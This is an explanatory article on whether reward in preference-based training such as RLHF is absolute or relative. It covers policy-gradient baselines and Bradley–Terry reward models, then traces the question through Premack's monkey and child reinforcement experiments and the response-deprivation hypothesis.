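# Absolute and relative reward in preference-based training

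## What it means for a reward to be absolute or relative

Preference-based training methods improve a machine-learning model using judgements of its outputs. Developers use them when nobody can write down a rule for what they want, such as a helpful reply or a good poem. A judge, usually a person, evaluates the outputs, and an algorithm uses the judgements to make small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT.

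The signal in preference-based training can naturally be described in two ways. On the absolute account, each output has an amount of reward by itself, and training strengthens the output by that amount. On the relative account, the signal is how an output compares with the others the model might have given, and without those alternatives there would be nothing to learn from. Choosing between these accounts is harder than it looks because people use "absolute" and "relative" for several different things.

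### A language model as a policy

A language model continues a piece of text, the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. In reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is therefore a policy whose actions are answers. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) write this policy as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under parameters $\theta$.

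Training by rewards attaches a number $R(x,y)$, the reward, to each answer and looks for parameters that make the expected reward as large as possible:

$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The expected reward for a prompt, usually written $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's reward multiplied by its probability. Training averages this over a collection of prompts. For an arithmetic problem, a checking program can supply the reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. No such program exists for a poem, so RLHF commonly uses comparisons. A comparison records which of two outputs a judge prefers, but not by how much or whether either is any good. Developers collect many comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any single output a score that serves as the reward.

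Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loop that follows. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimizer takes a small step in the parameters, often over thousands or millions of batches. A frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference model, computes the probability of the same answer. The training objective then subtracts a cost, the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's:

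$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second expectation in the formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. The scale of the reward matters with this penalty, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. The penalty is optional, and Lambert notes that many developers who adapted RLHF code to train models for reasoning tasks switched it off.

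### Four questions behind two words

Someone who calls a reward "relative" may be answering any of four questions, and the answers need not agree.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback by arity, the number of outputs judged together. A unary judgement, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up, concerns one output in isolation, and a binary judgement compares two. Unary feedback is convenient for detailed remarks, but nothing grounds it, so the judge has to apply a consistent standard from one output to the next. In a binary judgement, the other output serves as the standard. The distinction is not sharp, however, because according to the survey, ratings generally depend on the current policy as an implicit baseline.

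A set of judgements may determine only the order of the outputs, the order and the sizes of the gaps between them, or both of these and a true zero. The form of the judgements is a poor guide to how much they determine. Star ratings are numerical, but they may support little more than a rough order if one judge's three stars are another judge's four. Under the right assumptions, comparisons carry information about the sizes of the gaps, even though each one records only which output a judge preferred.

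The algorithm can scale each parameter update by the raw reward or by the difference between the reward and a baseline.

A further question is what the trained model ends up valuing, meaning which outputs it favours, in which situations, and whether that depends on the other options available to it. The calculations used in training constrain the answer but don't determine it.

In ordinary RLHF, reward can be relative at one stage of training and look absolute at another. Judges compare two outputs, but the reward model then scores each output alone, as if each had an amount of reward. The update commonly subtracts an average from that score, which makes the reward relative again.

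### The update and the baseline

The algorithms that made RLHF popular for language models are policy-gradient methods. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the algorithm samples an answer and then changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(R(x,y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer more likely. The bracket sets the sign and size of the move, so a positive number makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The constant $\alpha$ is the step size, and $b$ is the baseline, a number the algorithm subtracts from the reward, often the average reward. With $b = 0$, the update uses the raw reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the raw reward as how good the outcome was, and the adjusted reward as how good it was compared with what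 was expected. When $b$ equals the reward the policy would get on average, the bracket estimates the answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer is than that average.

Subtracting a baseline looks as though it should change what the policy learns. On average it changes nothing, and the reason, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives in a few lines, is that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are:

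$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A push of equal strength on every answer cancels, because no answer can gain probability unless another loses it. The baseline may depend on the prompt but has to be independent of the sampled answer. Han and Hu put the same fact in statistical terms: the expected update is the covariance between the reward and the gradient term, and a covariance depends only on deviations from the mean. A reward shift, which adds the same constant to every reward, therefore drops out. (This assumes one reward per answer. Where a policy can choose how long to go on collecting rewards, as in a game that it can leave early, a shift does change behaviour.)

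For concreteness, take a policy with only two possible answers, each of probability 0.5. Each answer has one adjustable parameter, its logit, and the probability of the better answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-(z_1 - z_2)})$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits of the better and the worse answer. Let the better answer earn 1 and the worse one 0. The expected update to the better answer's logit, with a step size of 1, is

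$$p(1-p)(R_1 - R_2) = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25.$$

Now let the rewards be 11 and 10. The gap is still 1 and the expected update is still 0.25.

A training run never takes the expected update, though. It takes sampled ones. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the better answer's logit is +0.5 if the policy happens to produce the better answer and −0.5 if it produces the worse one. Multiplying by $R - b$ gives these changes to the better answer's logit:

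| Rewards | Baseline | Better answer sampled | Worse answer sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | none | +5.5 | −5.0 | 0.25 |
| −1 and −2 | none | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |

With rewards of 11 and 10 and no baseline, whichever answer is sampled gets a large push upwards, and the better answer gains only from the small difference between its push of 5.5 and the worse answer's 5.0. With rewards of −1 and −2, sampling either answer makes it less likely, and the policy improves only because the worse answer is pushed down more. The standard deviation of a single update is 5.25 for rewards of 11 and 10, against 0.25 for rewards of 1 and 0, so it takes an average of 441 samples with the first pair to match the noise of one sample with the second.

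Noise of this size can ruin a run. A step size of 1 shows this clearly, though it is far too large for a real model. Drawing the worse answer once at a reward of 10 raises that answer's probability from 0.5 to more than 0.9999. The policy then almost never produces the better answer, so training has hardly any chance to correct the error. With the baseline, whichever answer is drawn, the better answer's probability rises to about 0.62. The absolute level of the reward can therefore determine what a particular run learns, even though it doesn't affect the average direction of learning.

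This is why practitioners use baselines. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a baseline reduces variance without adding bias, and that the best constant baseline is, in the limit he considers, the long-term average reward. For language models, the average may be some way from the best choice. Han and Hu point out that the average minimizes variance only if the reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the gradient term. But that size grows with answer length, which in practice correlates with reward.

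They also identify a case in which the shift does not cancel even on average. Large training systems typically generate answers with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The answers may also come from a somewhat older version of the policy. The standard correction multiplies each update by the current policy's probability for the answer divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. This ratio can become very large, so engineers cap it, and then the equal pushes no longer cancel.

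In the two-answer example, capping the ratios can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.8, while the samples come from an older version that gave it 0.5. The ratios are 1.6 for the better answer and 0.4 for the worse, and the algorithm caps them at 1.2. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected update to the better answer's logit is +0.12. With rewards of 11 and 10, it is −0.28, which makes the better answer less likely. If the algorithm first subtracts the average reward of the samples, the update is +0.14 in both cases. The raw reward behaves as an absolute quantity here, but only because of the cap. Han and Hu recommend estimating the covariance instead, which restores the update's invariance to adding a constant to every reward.

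### What comparisons determine

Measurement theory classifies scales by which features of their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the relative sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, but the zero and the unit are conventions. A ratio scale, such as mass, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. A reward that is absolute in the full sense, whose amounts can be called large, small or nil, needs at least a true zero.

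Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one output depend only on the reward gap, the difference between the scores of two outputs to the same prompt. In the form that Kaufmann and colleagues give, with a single answer in the place of a longer course of behaviour, it reads

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(R(x,y_2) - R(x,y_1)\bigr)},$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to". For rewards of 1 and 0 this is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. For 11 and 10 the exponent is −1 again and the answer is 73% again. Training a reward model means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, and any set of scores stays exactly as good after one adds a constant to all of them. If judges only ever compare answers to the same prompt, there is a separate free constant for every prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 3 for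 a piece of medical advice may then have nothing in common, although a baseline computed prompt by prompt removes the difference before it reaches the policy.

A judge who never errs picks the better output every time, however small or large the gap between the two, so error-free comparisons yield only an order. The survey observes that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative, because the frequency of the mistakes reflects the size of the gap. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts B about 1 unit below A and C about 2.9 units below A.

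Those numbers depend on the formula, however. Theoretical work sometimes replaces its S-shaped curve with a straight line. The same two frequencies then correspond to gaps of 0.46 and 0.90, which puts C about twice as far behind as B instead of three times. The frequencies do provide information about the gaps, but part of that information comes from an assumption about how people err.

The unit of reward is arbitrary too. Researchers often multiply the reward gap by a rationality coefficient, which is high for a careful judge and low for an erratic one. Only the product affects the judge's choices, so a careful judge with mild preferences can produce the same data as an erratic judge with strong ones. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers can identify the coefficient only by calibrating the judge against a known reward function.

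*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) addresses the general problem that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. It classifies data sources and later uses of the reward by which changes to the reward leave them unaffected. This seems the right way to judge whether a missing zero matters. Shifting the reward by a constant changes neither the comparisons nor an update with a proper baseline, so the missing zero does no harm when the two are used together. It would do harm in a use that needs a threshold, such as a rule to withhold every answer with a negative score.

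A similar result holds in expected-utility theory, for a different reason. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing the average of some utility. We can measure this utility by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then finding the gamble between those two that the person finds exactly as attractive as getting some middling outcome for certain. If that gamble gives the best outcome with a probability of 0.7, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary. Starting from 10 and 11 would give the middling outcome a utility of 10.7, and starting from 0 and 100 would give it 70. In general, replacing $u$ by $au + b$ with $a > 0$ turns every average $\mathbb{E}[u]$ into $a\,\mathbb{E}[u] + b$, which leaves the ranking of all gambles unchanged, so the person's choices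 cannot reveal $a$ or $b$. Such utilities form an interval scale, on which it is meaningful to say that the middling outcome lies 70% of the way from worst to best, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another.

The theorem describes an ideal chooser, and real judges probably fall short of that ideal. In a chapter on the nature of preferences, Lambert notes that people's preferences shift as they label successive examples, and that how an interface displays the options affects which one they pick.

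### What reaches the trained model

The same chapter warns that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment. Policy gradient training does not directly install either kind in a model. In the basic method, the reward is not in the text the policy reads and only multiplies a change in its parameters. Suppose two copies of a model train on the same samples with the average reward subtracted, one with rewards of 1 and 0 and the other with rewards of 11 and 10. They receive identical updates and finish with identical parameters, so nothing in the finished model can depend on whether the good answer earned 1 or 11.

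Training with a relative reward can produce a model that values things absolutely. If the polite answer beats the rude one in every pair, the policy may become polite and remain so even when there is no rude alternative. It may instead learn a disposition that depends on the available options, such as choosing the more polite of two offered replies, however rude both are. The update formula allows either result, so telling them apart requires experiments that vary the options and check whether the behaviour changes.

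The opposite mistake is to treat the reward model's score as an amount of goodness because it is a single number. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word "reward" to research on operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an act change how often an animal performs it. According to the paper, a reward in that research is a scale of how good an action is. The paper lists among the assumptions behind RLHF that a higher raw reward corresponds to better behaviour. This is reasonable for two answers to the same prompt, as far as the reward model is accurate, because the higher score predicts which answer the judges would prefer. Comparisons within prompts do not support the assumption for a single answer or for answers to different prompts.

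## Premack's experiments with a monkey and with first-graders

Researchers in operant conditioning, the field that gave machine learning the word "reward", also disagreed about whether rewards are absolute. The traditional view was that food, water or a mate is rewarding in itself. In 1959 the psychologist David Premack proposed that nothing is rewarding in itself, and that an animal is rewarded for an act by the chance to do something else that it does more often.

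### Reinforcers that work everywhere

Psychologists call a consequence that makes the preceding act more frequent a reinforcer. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, gave the classic statement of how reinforcers work, the law of effect. Acts closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation in which they occur, and acts followed by discomfort become less firmly connected with it. The law treats satisfaction as an amount, with more satisfaction producing a stronger connection.

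Thorndike thought that what satisfies an animal depends on its condition. Food satisfies a hungry animal, and sleep satisfies a tired one. His law is absolute only in the sense that, for an animal in a given condition, a satisfier should strengthen whatever act it follows.

Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that an animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, relayed the complaint that this comes close to saying that the animal does what it does because it does it. Clark Hull, whose theory of learning gave the law of effect a central place, tried to define a reinforcer independently of the behavior it explains, as whatever reduces a bodily drive such as hunger. But nobody could say what all the relevant bodily events had in common. For example, turning off a light can reinforce a rat's lever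 pressing, and the physiology behind this was unknown.

*On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (Meehl, 1950) defends the law without relying on physiology. Meehl imagined a Martian watching a hungry rat learn to turn right in a T-shaped maze. A right turn brings the rat closer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a cup of sunflower seeds. By varying these one at a time, the Martian finds that only the seeds matter. It then finds that seeds also strengthen chain-pulling, lever-pressing and marble-rolling, and that other reinforcers carry over from one act to another in the same way. Meehl called such reinforcers trans-situational, and his "Weak Law of Effect" claims that all reinforcers are trans-situational. The claim isn't circular, because it could be disproved by a stimulus that strengthens one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn.

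This view is attractive because a single test yields predictions about every other act. Meehl observed that when food fails to strengthen a response, an animal psychologist looks for a fault in the apparatus or the task and almost never suspects the food.

### Premack's rule

In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, Premack (1959) treated activities rather than stimuli as reinforcers, for example, eating rather than food. The experimenter first measures each activity's independent rate, which is how often the animal does it when access is unrestricted. The animal must then do one activity, the instrumental response, to gain access to another, the contingent response. Premack's rule is that the contingent response reinforces the instrumental response if and only if the contingent response has the higher independent rate.

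Suppose an animal does A 100 times an hour, B 50 times and C 20 times. According to the rule, A reinforces B and C, B reinforces only C, and C reinforces neither of the others. Whether B is a reinforcer therefore depends on which activity it is supposed to reinforce.

An experimenter who tested only A and C would conclude that reinforcers are absolute, since A always works and C never does. Premack thought this was roughly what had happened. The usual experiment gave food to a hungry rat for pressing a bar, and a hungry rat eats at a higher rate than it presses bars. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan make the same point in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings* (1991), a review of attempts to predict what will work as a reinforcer. They note that Meehl's trans-situational reinforcer is the activity at the top of the ranking, which makes it a special case of Premack's rule.

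This account needs no special treatment of hunger, because hunger works by raising the rate of eating. To support this, Premack combined two older studies of rats fed on a fixed schedule. In one, the rats ate fastest at their usual mealtime and more slowly before and after it. In the other, rats that had found food by running down an alley also ran fastest at their usual mealtime. Running speed therefore followed the rate of eating and not simply the hours without food. A drive theorist could reply that the drive itself peaks at mealtimes, but we can already predict running speed by watching rats eat, so the drive would add little.

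### The monkey experiments

Premack's first test used one Cebus monkey, a kind known for handling things. He fixed devices to its home cage, one at a time, and counted how often the monkey operated each in a 90-minute session. It averaged about 20 operations per session for a bin behind a small light door, 50 for a lever and 100 for a hinged door. He then paired the lever with the hinged door and locked one of them, so that the monkey had to operate the free device to unlock the other for a single use.

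When pressing the lever unlocked the door, lever presses rose from about 50 to about 120 a session. Door openings averaged about 80 and did not rise when opening the door unlocked the lever. Finally, Premack removed the door. The monkey still pressed the lever 78 and 56 times in the next two sessions before dropping below its original rate, as one would expect if the earlier pairing had strengthened the habit.

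This evidence is thin, and Premack offered it mainly to illustrate a method. It comes from one monkey and one pair of devices, with six sessions under each arrangement. Daily testing also made the monkey less active overall. This decline makes the rise in lever pressing more impressive, but it could have hidden a weak reinforcing effect on door opening. Premack couldn't rule out that lever presses had no effect on door openings because the presses seldom came soon after the openings. Most importantly for the dispute, the experiment had only two activities, so none ranked between two others. A believer in absolute reinforcers could accept all the results and say that opening the door is a reinforcer and pressing the lever is not.

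In 1963, Premack tested the middle case by giving four Cebus monkeys four devices: a plunger, a lever, a door and a second lever that moved horizontally. *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation* reports clear and consistent preferences in only one monkey, Chicko. The table gives Chicko's average number of operations per one-hour session. Each row is a device Chicko had to operate, with its independent rate in brackets, and each column is the device this unlocked.

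| Device operated | Unlocks plunger | Unlocks lever | Unlocks door | Unlocks horizontal lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunger (78) | – | 246 | 214 | 243 |
| Lever (270) | not tested | – | 245 | 342 |
| Door (382) | 298 | not tested | – | 467 |
| Horizontal lever (543) | 382 | not tested | 424 | – |

Chicko's use of the plunger nearly tripled, from 78 to 214, when it gave access to the door, but use of the horizontal lever fell from 543 to 424 when it gave access to the same door. The door therefore reinforced one activity but not another in the same animal, without any change in its feeding. Premack believed this was the first direct test of Meehl's assumption, and suggested that the assumption had survived largely because nobody had tested it.

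One result in the table fits the rule badly. Chicko opened the door much more often than it pressed the ordinary lever, 382 times against 270, yet it did not press the lever more when doing so unlocked the door. Premack treated the door and the lever as about equal because Chicko's preference between them was inconsistent when both were free. That is reasonable, but whether the rule held without exception for Chicko then depends on a judgement about which differences count.

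The results from the other three monkeys are less informative. Willy had no reliable preferences and showed no reinforcement, as the rule predicts, but a theory that nothing was a reinforcer would predict the same. Bimbo and Gimbel gave mixed results. Gimbel operated the horizontal lever 424 times an hour and the plunger 131 times, so the rule clearly predicts that access to the horizontal lever would increase use of the plunger, but use of the plunger fell to 82.

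### Candy and pinball

Eating was the hardest case for Premack because experimenters routinely used it as a reinforcer but had hardly ever tried to reinforce it. Rats were unsuitable because they eat faster than they do most things an experimenter can easily count, so children were more promising subjects.

Premack tested all 33 first-graders at a public school, whose average age was 6.7 years. Each child first spent 15 minutes with a pinball machine and a dispenser that delivered chocolates one at a time, both freely available. Psychologists call a measurement taken with every activity available a free baseline, which is unrelated to the reward baseline that an algorithm subtracts. Twenty children played pinball more often than they ate a chocolate. Premack counted the other 13 as eaters, including three who did both equally often.

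Three or four days later each child had another 15 minutes, but now had to do one activity to get access to the other. Premack randomly assigned half of the pinball players to eat a piece of candy before each play. The other half could play freely but had to play to get candy. He divided the eaters the same way. Among both players and eaters, the children who had to do their less frequent activity to get to the more frequent one were the experimental group, and the rest were controls.

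Among the pinball players, the median increase in candy eaten was 19 pieces in the experimental group and 4 among the controls. The median is more informative than the mean here because one child's increase was 81 pieces. Among the eaters, the median increase in pinball plays was 9 in the experimental group and 0 among the controls. So the opportunity to play pinball made some children eat more, and the opportunity to eat made others play more.

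Children who wanted pinball tended to fiddle with the locked machine and ignore the candy, and those who wanted candy stood by the empty dish. If a child had not responded after three minutes, the experimenter reminded the child that there were two games. If that failed, he wondered aloud what would happen if the child ate a piece of candy or played the machine, whichever was needed. He stopped prompting once the child had done one activity and then the other. Children may have inferred from the prompts what the adult wanted, and controls would have needed the prompts less because they could go straight to their favourite activity. A remark or two seems unlikely to explain 19 extra pieces of candy, but a version without prompts would have been better evidence. The fiddling counts against another explanation, that children turned to the second activity only to fill time while their favourite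 was unavailable.

The study supports only half of the rule. Premack reported changes only in each child's less frequent activity, so his figures don't show whether candy would have failed to increase pinball among the children who preferred pinball. Someone who thinks that candy and pinball are both absolute reinforcers can easily explain the results, but has to give up the idea that eating belongs to a special class of activities that reinforce others and cannot themselves be reinforced.

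### Reversing the order in the same rats

Chicko's results also do not rule out the absolute view. Meehl's disproof requires a response that the animal is known to be able to learn, and nothing in the experiment strengthened Chicko's use of the horizontal lever. Perhaps nothing could have, if 543 operations an hour was already close to the limit.

An experiment Premack published in 1962 avoids this problem because each of its two activities could be strengthened. As Eisenberger et al. (1967) describe it, Premack arranged conditions so that the same rats ran in a wheel more than they drank at one time and drank more than they ran at another. Each time, the more frequent activity reinforced the less frequent one. *The economics of reinforcement*, a Tufts University teaching handout on Premack's work, attributes the reversal to water deprivation. Rats with plenty of water prefer to run and will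 drink more for the chance to do so, while thirsty rats prefer to drink and will run more to get water.

But the rats' thirst was changed, so Meehl's supporters can reply that his law was about a stimulus together with a schedule of deprivation, and that water for a thirsty rat and water for a rat that has had plenty are different cases. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan acknowledge that the reversal can even be read as support for Meehl's view that long-term deprivation makes something a reinforcer. This weakens the reversal as evidence against absolute reinforcers. Chicko's door is stronger evidence, despite coming from one monkey, because it changed its role with no change in deprivation.

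### What a ranking leaves out

The rule's practical advantage is that it allows predictions before any training. One watches what an individual does when free to choose, and then allows a frequent activity only after a rarer one. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan cite a summer camp where boys aged 10 to 12 had to brush their teeth before they could swim, which greatly increased toothbrushing. The rule also explains why a reward that works for one child fails with another, without assuming that either child is unusual.

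Premack's account is only partly relative. Each activity has its own rate, and only its effect on another activity depends on comparing the two rates. Similarly, a reward model scores each answer and predicts preferences from the difference between two scores.

Comparing rates also requires comparable units, and it isn't obvious how many plays of pinball equal one chocolate. If Premack had cut the chocolates in half, some of the pinball players might have counted as eaters without any change in what they liked. Aware of the problem, he proposed in 1959 to count the smallest natural unit of each activity. By 1963 he preferred to measure the share of the available time that an animal spent on each activity. On that measure, Chicko's four devices ranked in the same order, from 22% of the time for the horizontal lever to 4% for the plunger.

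Even with good units, a ranking is only ordinal, so it can't predict how large an effect will be. Premack had suggested that, ideally, the instrumental response would rise to the independent rate of the contingent response. The first monkey's lever presses rose to 120, above the door's independent rate of 100, while Chicko's use of the plunger rose only to 243, far below the horizontal lever's 543. A more frequent contingent response also didn't reliably have a larger effect. The ordinary lever, the door and the horizontal lever had independent rates of 270, 382 and 543, but they raised use of the plunger to 246, 214 and 243, respectively. Premack said he was still looking for the function that would predict the new rate from the two independent rates.

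The ranking also doesn't include how much of one activity is required for access to the other. In the monkey's cage, one lever press opened the door once. Premack could have required ten presses per opening, or allowed ten openings per press, without changing the independent rates of the two activities. Later experimenters did vary this ratio, and found ratios at which the less frequent activity reinforces the more frequent one.

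## Response deprivation: when a less preferred activity reinforces a more preferred one

Earlier tests of Premack's rule mostly used instrumental responses that took up little of the subject's time. Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967), in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement in the Contingency Situation?*, tested whether the rule also holds for people who already do the instrumental response a lot by choice. They found that it didn't, and explaining why led them to a different rule, under which a less preferred activity can reinforce a more preferred one.

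### A wheel, a bar and a knob

Thirty-nine college students each sat in front of a metal bar and a wheel with a handle. For five minutes they could turn the wheel and press the bar as they liked. For the next five minutes a brake held the wheel, and each press of the bar released it for 10 seconds. In the first five minutes, 36 of the students had spent more time turning than pressing, so Premack's rule predicts that all 36 would press more once pressing unlocked the wheel.

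The researchers split these 36 students by how much they had pressed the bar when they didn't have to. Of the 18 who had pressed least, typically about 1% of the time, 14 now pressed more, compared with 7 of the 18 who had pressed most, typically 22% of the time. Both groups preferred the wheel, so preferring the contingent response is not enough for reinforcement.

Eisenberger and colleagues looked for explanations that would be consistent with the rule. Some students might have tired of the wheel by the end of the free period, but none of the 13 students who had failed to press more and had complete records showed such a switch. Interest in the bar might also have been fading, which would hide a reinforcing effect. But when they projected each student's trend forward, 15 of the 18 infrequent pressers pressed more than projected, compared with 7 of the 15 frequent pressers with usable records.

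A better explanation was that unlocking the wheel took too few bar presses. Thirty well-spaced presses kept it unlocked for the full five minutes, so a student who already pressed the bar often could turn the wheel as much as before without pressing more.

That left three possibilities. Reinforcement might require that the person prefer the contingent response and rarely do the instrumental one. It might require that the person prefer the contingent response and that the schedule cut access to it unless they do more of the instrumental response. Or cutting access might be enough by itself, whichever activity the person prefers.

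To decide between these hypotheses, the researchers swapped the two activities. Twenty-seven new students had to turn the wheel through 10 full revolutions for each press of the bar. For 21 of them, turning the wheel was the preferred activity and took up a median of 35% of the time, but their usual amount of turning was too little to allow their usual amount of pressing. Only the hypothesis that restricting the contingent response is enough by itself predicts that these 21 would turn the wheel more. Sixteen of them did, and the median rose from 323 to 695 eighths of a revolution. This ruled out both hypotheses that required the contingent response to be the preferred one.

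A third experiment tested whether the students had turned the wheel more because they had lost most of their access to the bar and had nothing else to do. After the same free period, the experimenter told 11 students not to press the bar at all. Eight of them had pressed the bar often enough in the free period to meet the previous experiment's criterion for deprivation. All eight turned the wheel less, with the median falling from 226 eighths of a revolution to 106, so losing the bar does not by itself increase turning.

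However, the experimenter had explained the ten-to-one terms, which may have sounded like a request to turn the wheel. The fourth experiment therefore gave 25 high-school students a lever and a knob and let them discover that ten operations of the knob unlocked the lever once. Twelve of them preferred the knob, were still using the lever late in the free period and met the deprivation criterion. Ten of these 12 used the knob more, and the median rose from 40.5 operations to 160. The median was still 132 in a final period when both devices were free again, which is hard to explain as compliance with a request.

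Another 12 students had stopped touching the lever by the second half of the free period, and 11 of them used the knob less when it controlled the lever. Excluding them seems fair, since one can't deprive people of something they have already given up. But the sessions lasted only five minutes and used devices the students had little reason to care about, so they show that the reversal can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

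### The response-deprivation condition

Eisenberger and colleagues had already written their rule as an inequality. William Timberlake and James Allison made it the centre of a theory in 1974, and called it the response-deprivation hypothesis. A schedule produces response deprivation when

$$\frac{I}{C} > \frac{O_i}{O_c}.$$

Here $I$ is the amount of the instrumental response that the schedule requires, and $C$ is the amount of the contingent response that it allows in return. $O_i$ and $O_c$ are the amounts of the instrumental and contingent responses in the free baseline. The left side is the ratio of the two responses that the schedule imposes, and the right side is their ratio when the individual is left alone. If the inequality holds, an individual who does the usual amount of the instrumental response gets less than the usual amount of the contingent response, and the hypothesis predicts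 that the instrumental response will increase.

Suppose a child colours 20 pages and does 5 sums in an afternoon when free to choose, a baseline ratio of 4 pages per sum. The teacher then requires 10 pages of colouring for each sum. This ratio is higher than the baseline, so the usual 20 pages would allow only 2 sums, and the child would have to colour 50 pages to do all 5. The hypothesis predicts that the child will colour more than 20 pages, even though the child likes colouring better than sums.

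The opposite inequality, $I/C < O_i/O_c$, describes an excess. If every two pages of colouring bring one compulsory sum, the ratio is 2, and the usual 20 pages now bring 10 sums instead of 5. The child can avoid the extra sums only by colouring less, so colouring should fall. This prediction requires the sums to be compulsory, because otherwise the child could colour the usual 20 pages, do the usual 5 sums and ignore the rest. At four pages per sum, the schedule matches the baseline and the theory predicts no change, although every sum still follows some colouring.

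When the schedule exchanges the activities one for one, this condition reduces to Premack's rule. Then $I/C = 1$, and the inequality becomes $O_c > O_i$, so the contingent response must have the higher free rate. Nearly all of Premack's schedules were of this kind. His monkey Chicko, for example, operated the horizontal lever 543 times an hour and the door 382 times, a ratio of 1.42. The schedule required one lever operation per door opening, which is below that ratio, and the door failed to reinforce the lever. If each opening had required two operations, Chicko's usual 543 would have produced only about 271 openings, and the condition predicts that the door would have reinforced the lever.

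The condition also avoids Premack's difficulty with units, because it never compares an amount of one activity with an amount of the other. $I$ and $O_i$ must share a unit, and so must $C$ and $O_c$, but counting half-pages instead of pages doubles both sides of the inequality and so doesn't affect whether it holds. Likewise, cutting Premack's chocolates in half would not have changed whether a given schedule deprived a child of pinball.

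### Reward and punishment from the same music

According to *Response deprivation and response satiation as determinants of instrumental performance* (Heth and Warren, 1978), Timberlake and Allison had recognized that an excess also creates conflict but had not proposed that it would reduce the instrumental response. Heth and Warren tested both deprivation and excess with 16 university students. In the free baseline, one button gave five seconds of coloured lights and another gave five seconds of music. They then disconnected the music button, so that music came only after the lights. Five seconds of lights brought one second of music for half the students and 15 seconds for the other half.

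All eight students with too little music turned on the lights more than before, and their average rose from 75 to 159 seconds per four-minute session. All eight with too much music turned on the lights less, and their average fell from 81 to 37 seconds. The same music therefore acted as a reward for one group and as a punishment for the other, depending only on how much of it came with the lights.

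Part of the fall occurred because fifteen seconds of music after every five seconds of lights left time for at most 60 seconds of lights, less than most of these students had chosen before. Heth and Warren therefore expressed the time spent on lights as a share of the time when no music was playing. This share still fell from 58% to 31% with too much music, and rose from 60% to 77% with too little.

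They also proposed a rule for the size of the change, which Premack had been unable to provide. People adjust until the gain in one stimulus offsets the loss in the other, so that

$$X_i + X_c = O_i + O_c,$$

where $X_i$ and $X_c$ are the amounts under the schedule. Since the schedule fixes $X_c$ at $(C/I)X_i$, this gives

$$X_i = \frac{I\,(O_i + O_c)}{I + C}.$$

Given the group averages, the formula predicts 157 seconds of lights for the deprived students and 44 seconds for the others, close to the observed 159 and 37. But the formula only requires the total time with something switched on to stay constant. It would also fit students who wanted some entertainment for about three-quarters of the session and didn't much mind which kind, so the close fit is weak evidence that the deprived students were working for music.

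### Reversals in rats and in classrooms

One objection to Premack's reversal of running and drinking is that he had changed the rats' thirst. Changing only the exchange rate avoids it. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a 1979 experiment by Timberlake and Wozny in which rats ran more when the schedule restricted eating relative to running, and ate more when it restricted running relative to eating. The rats' deprivation outside the sessions was the same in both cases.

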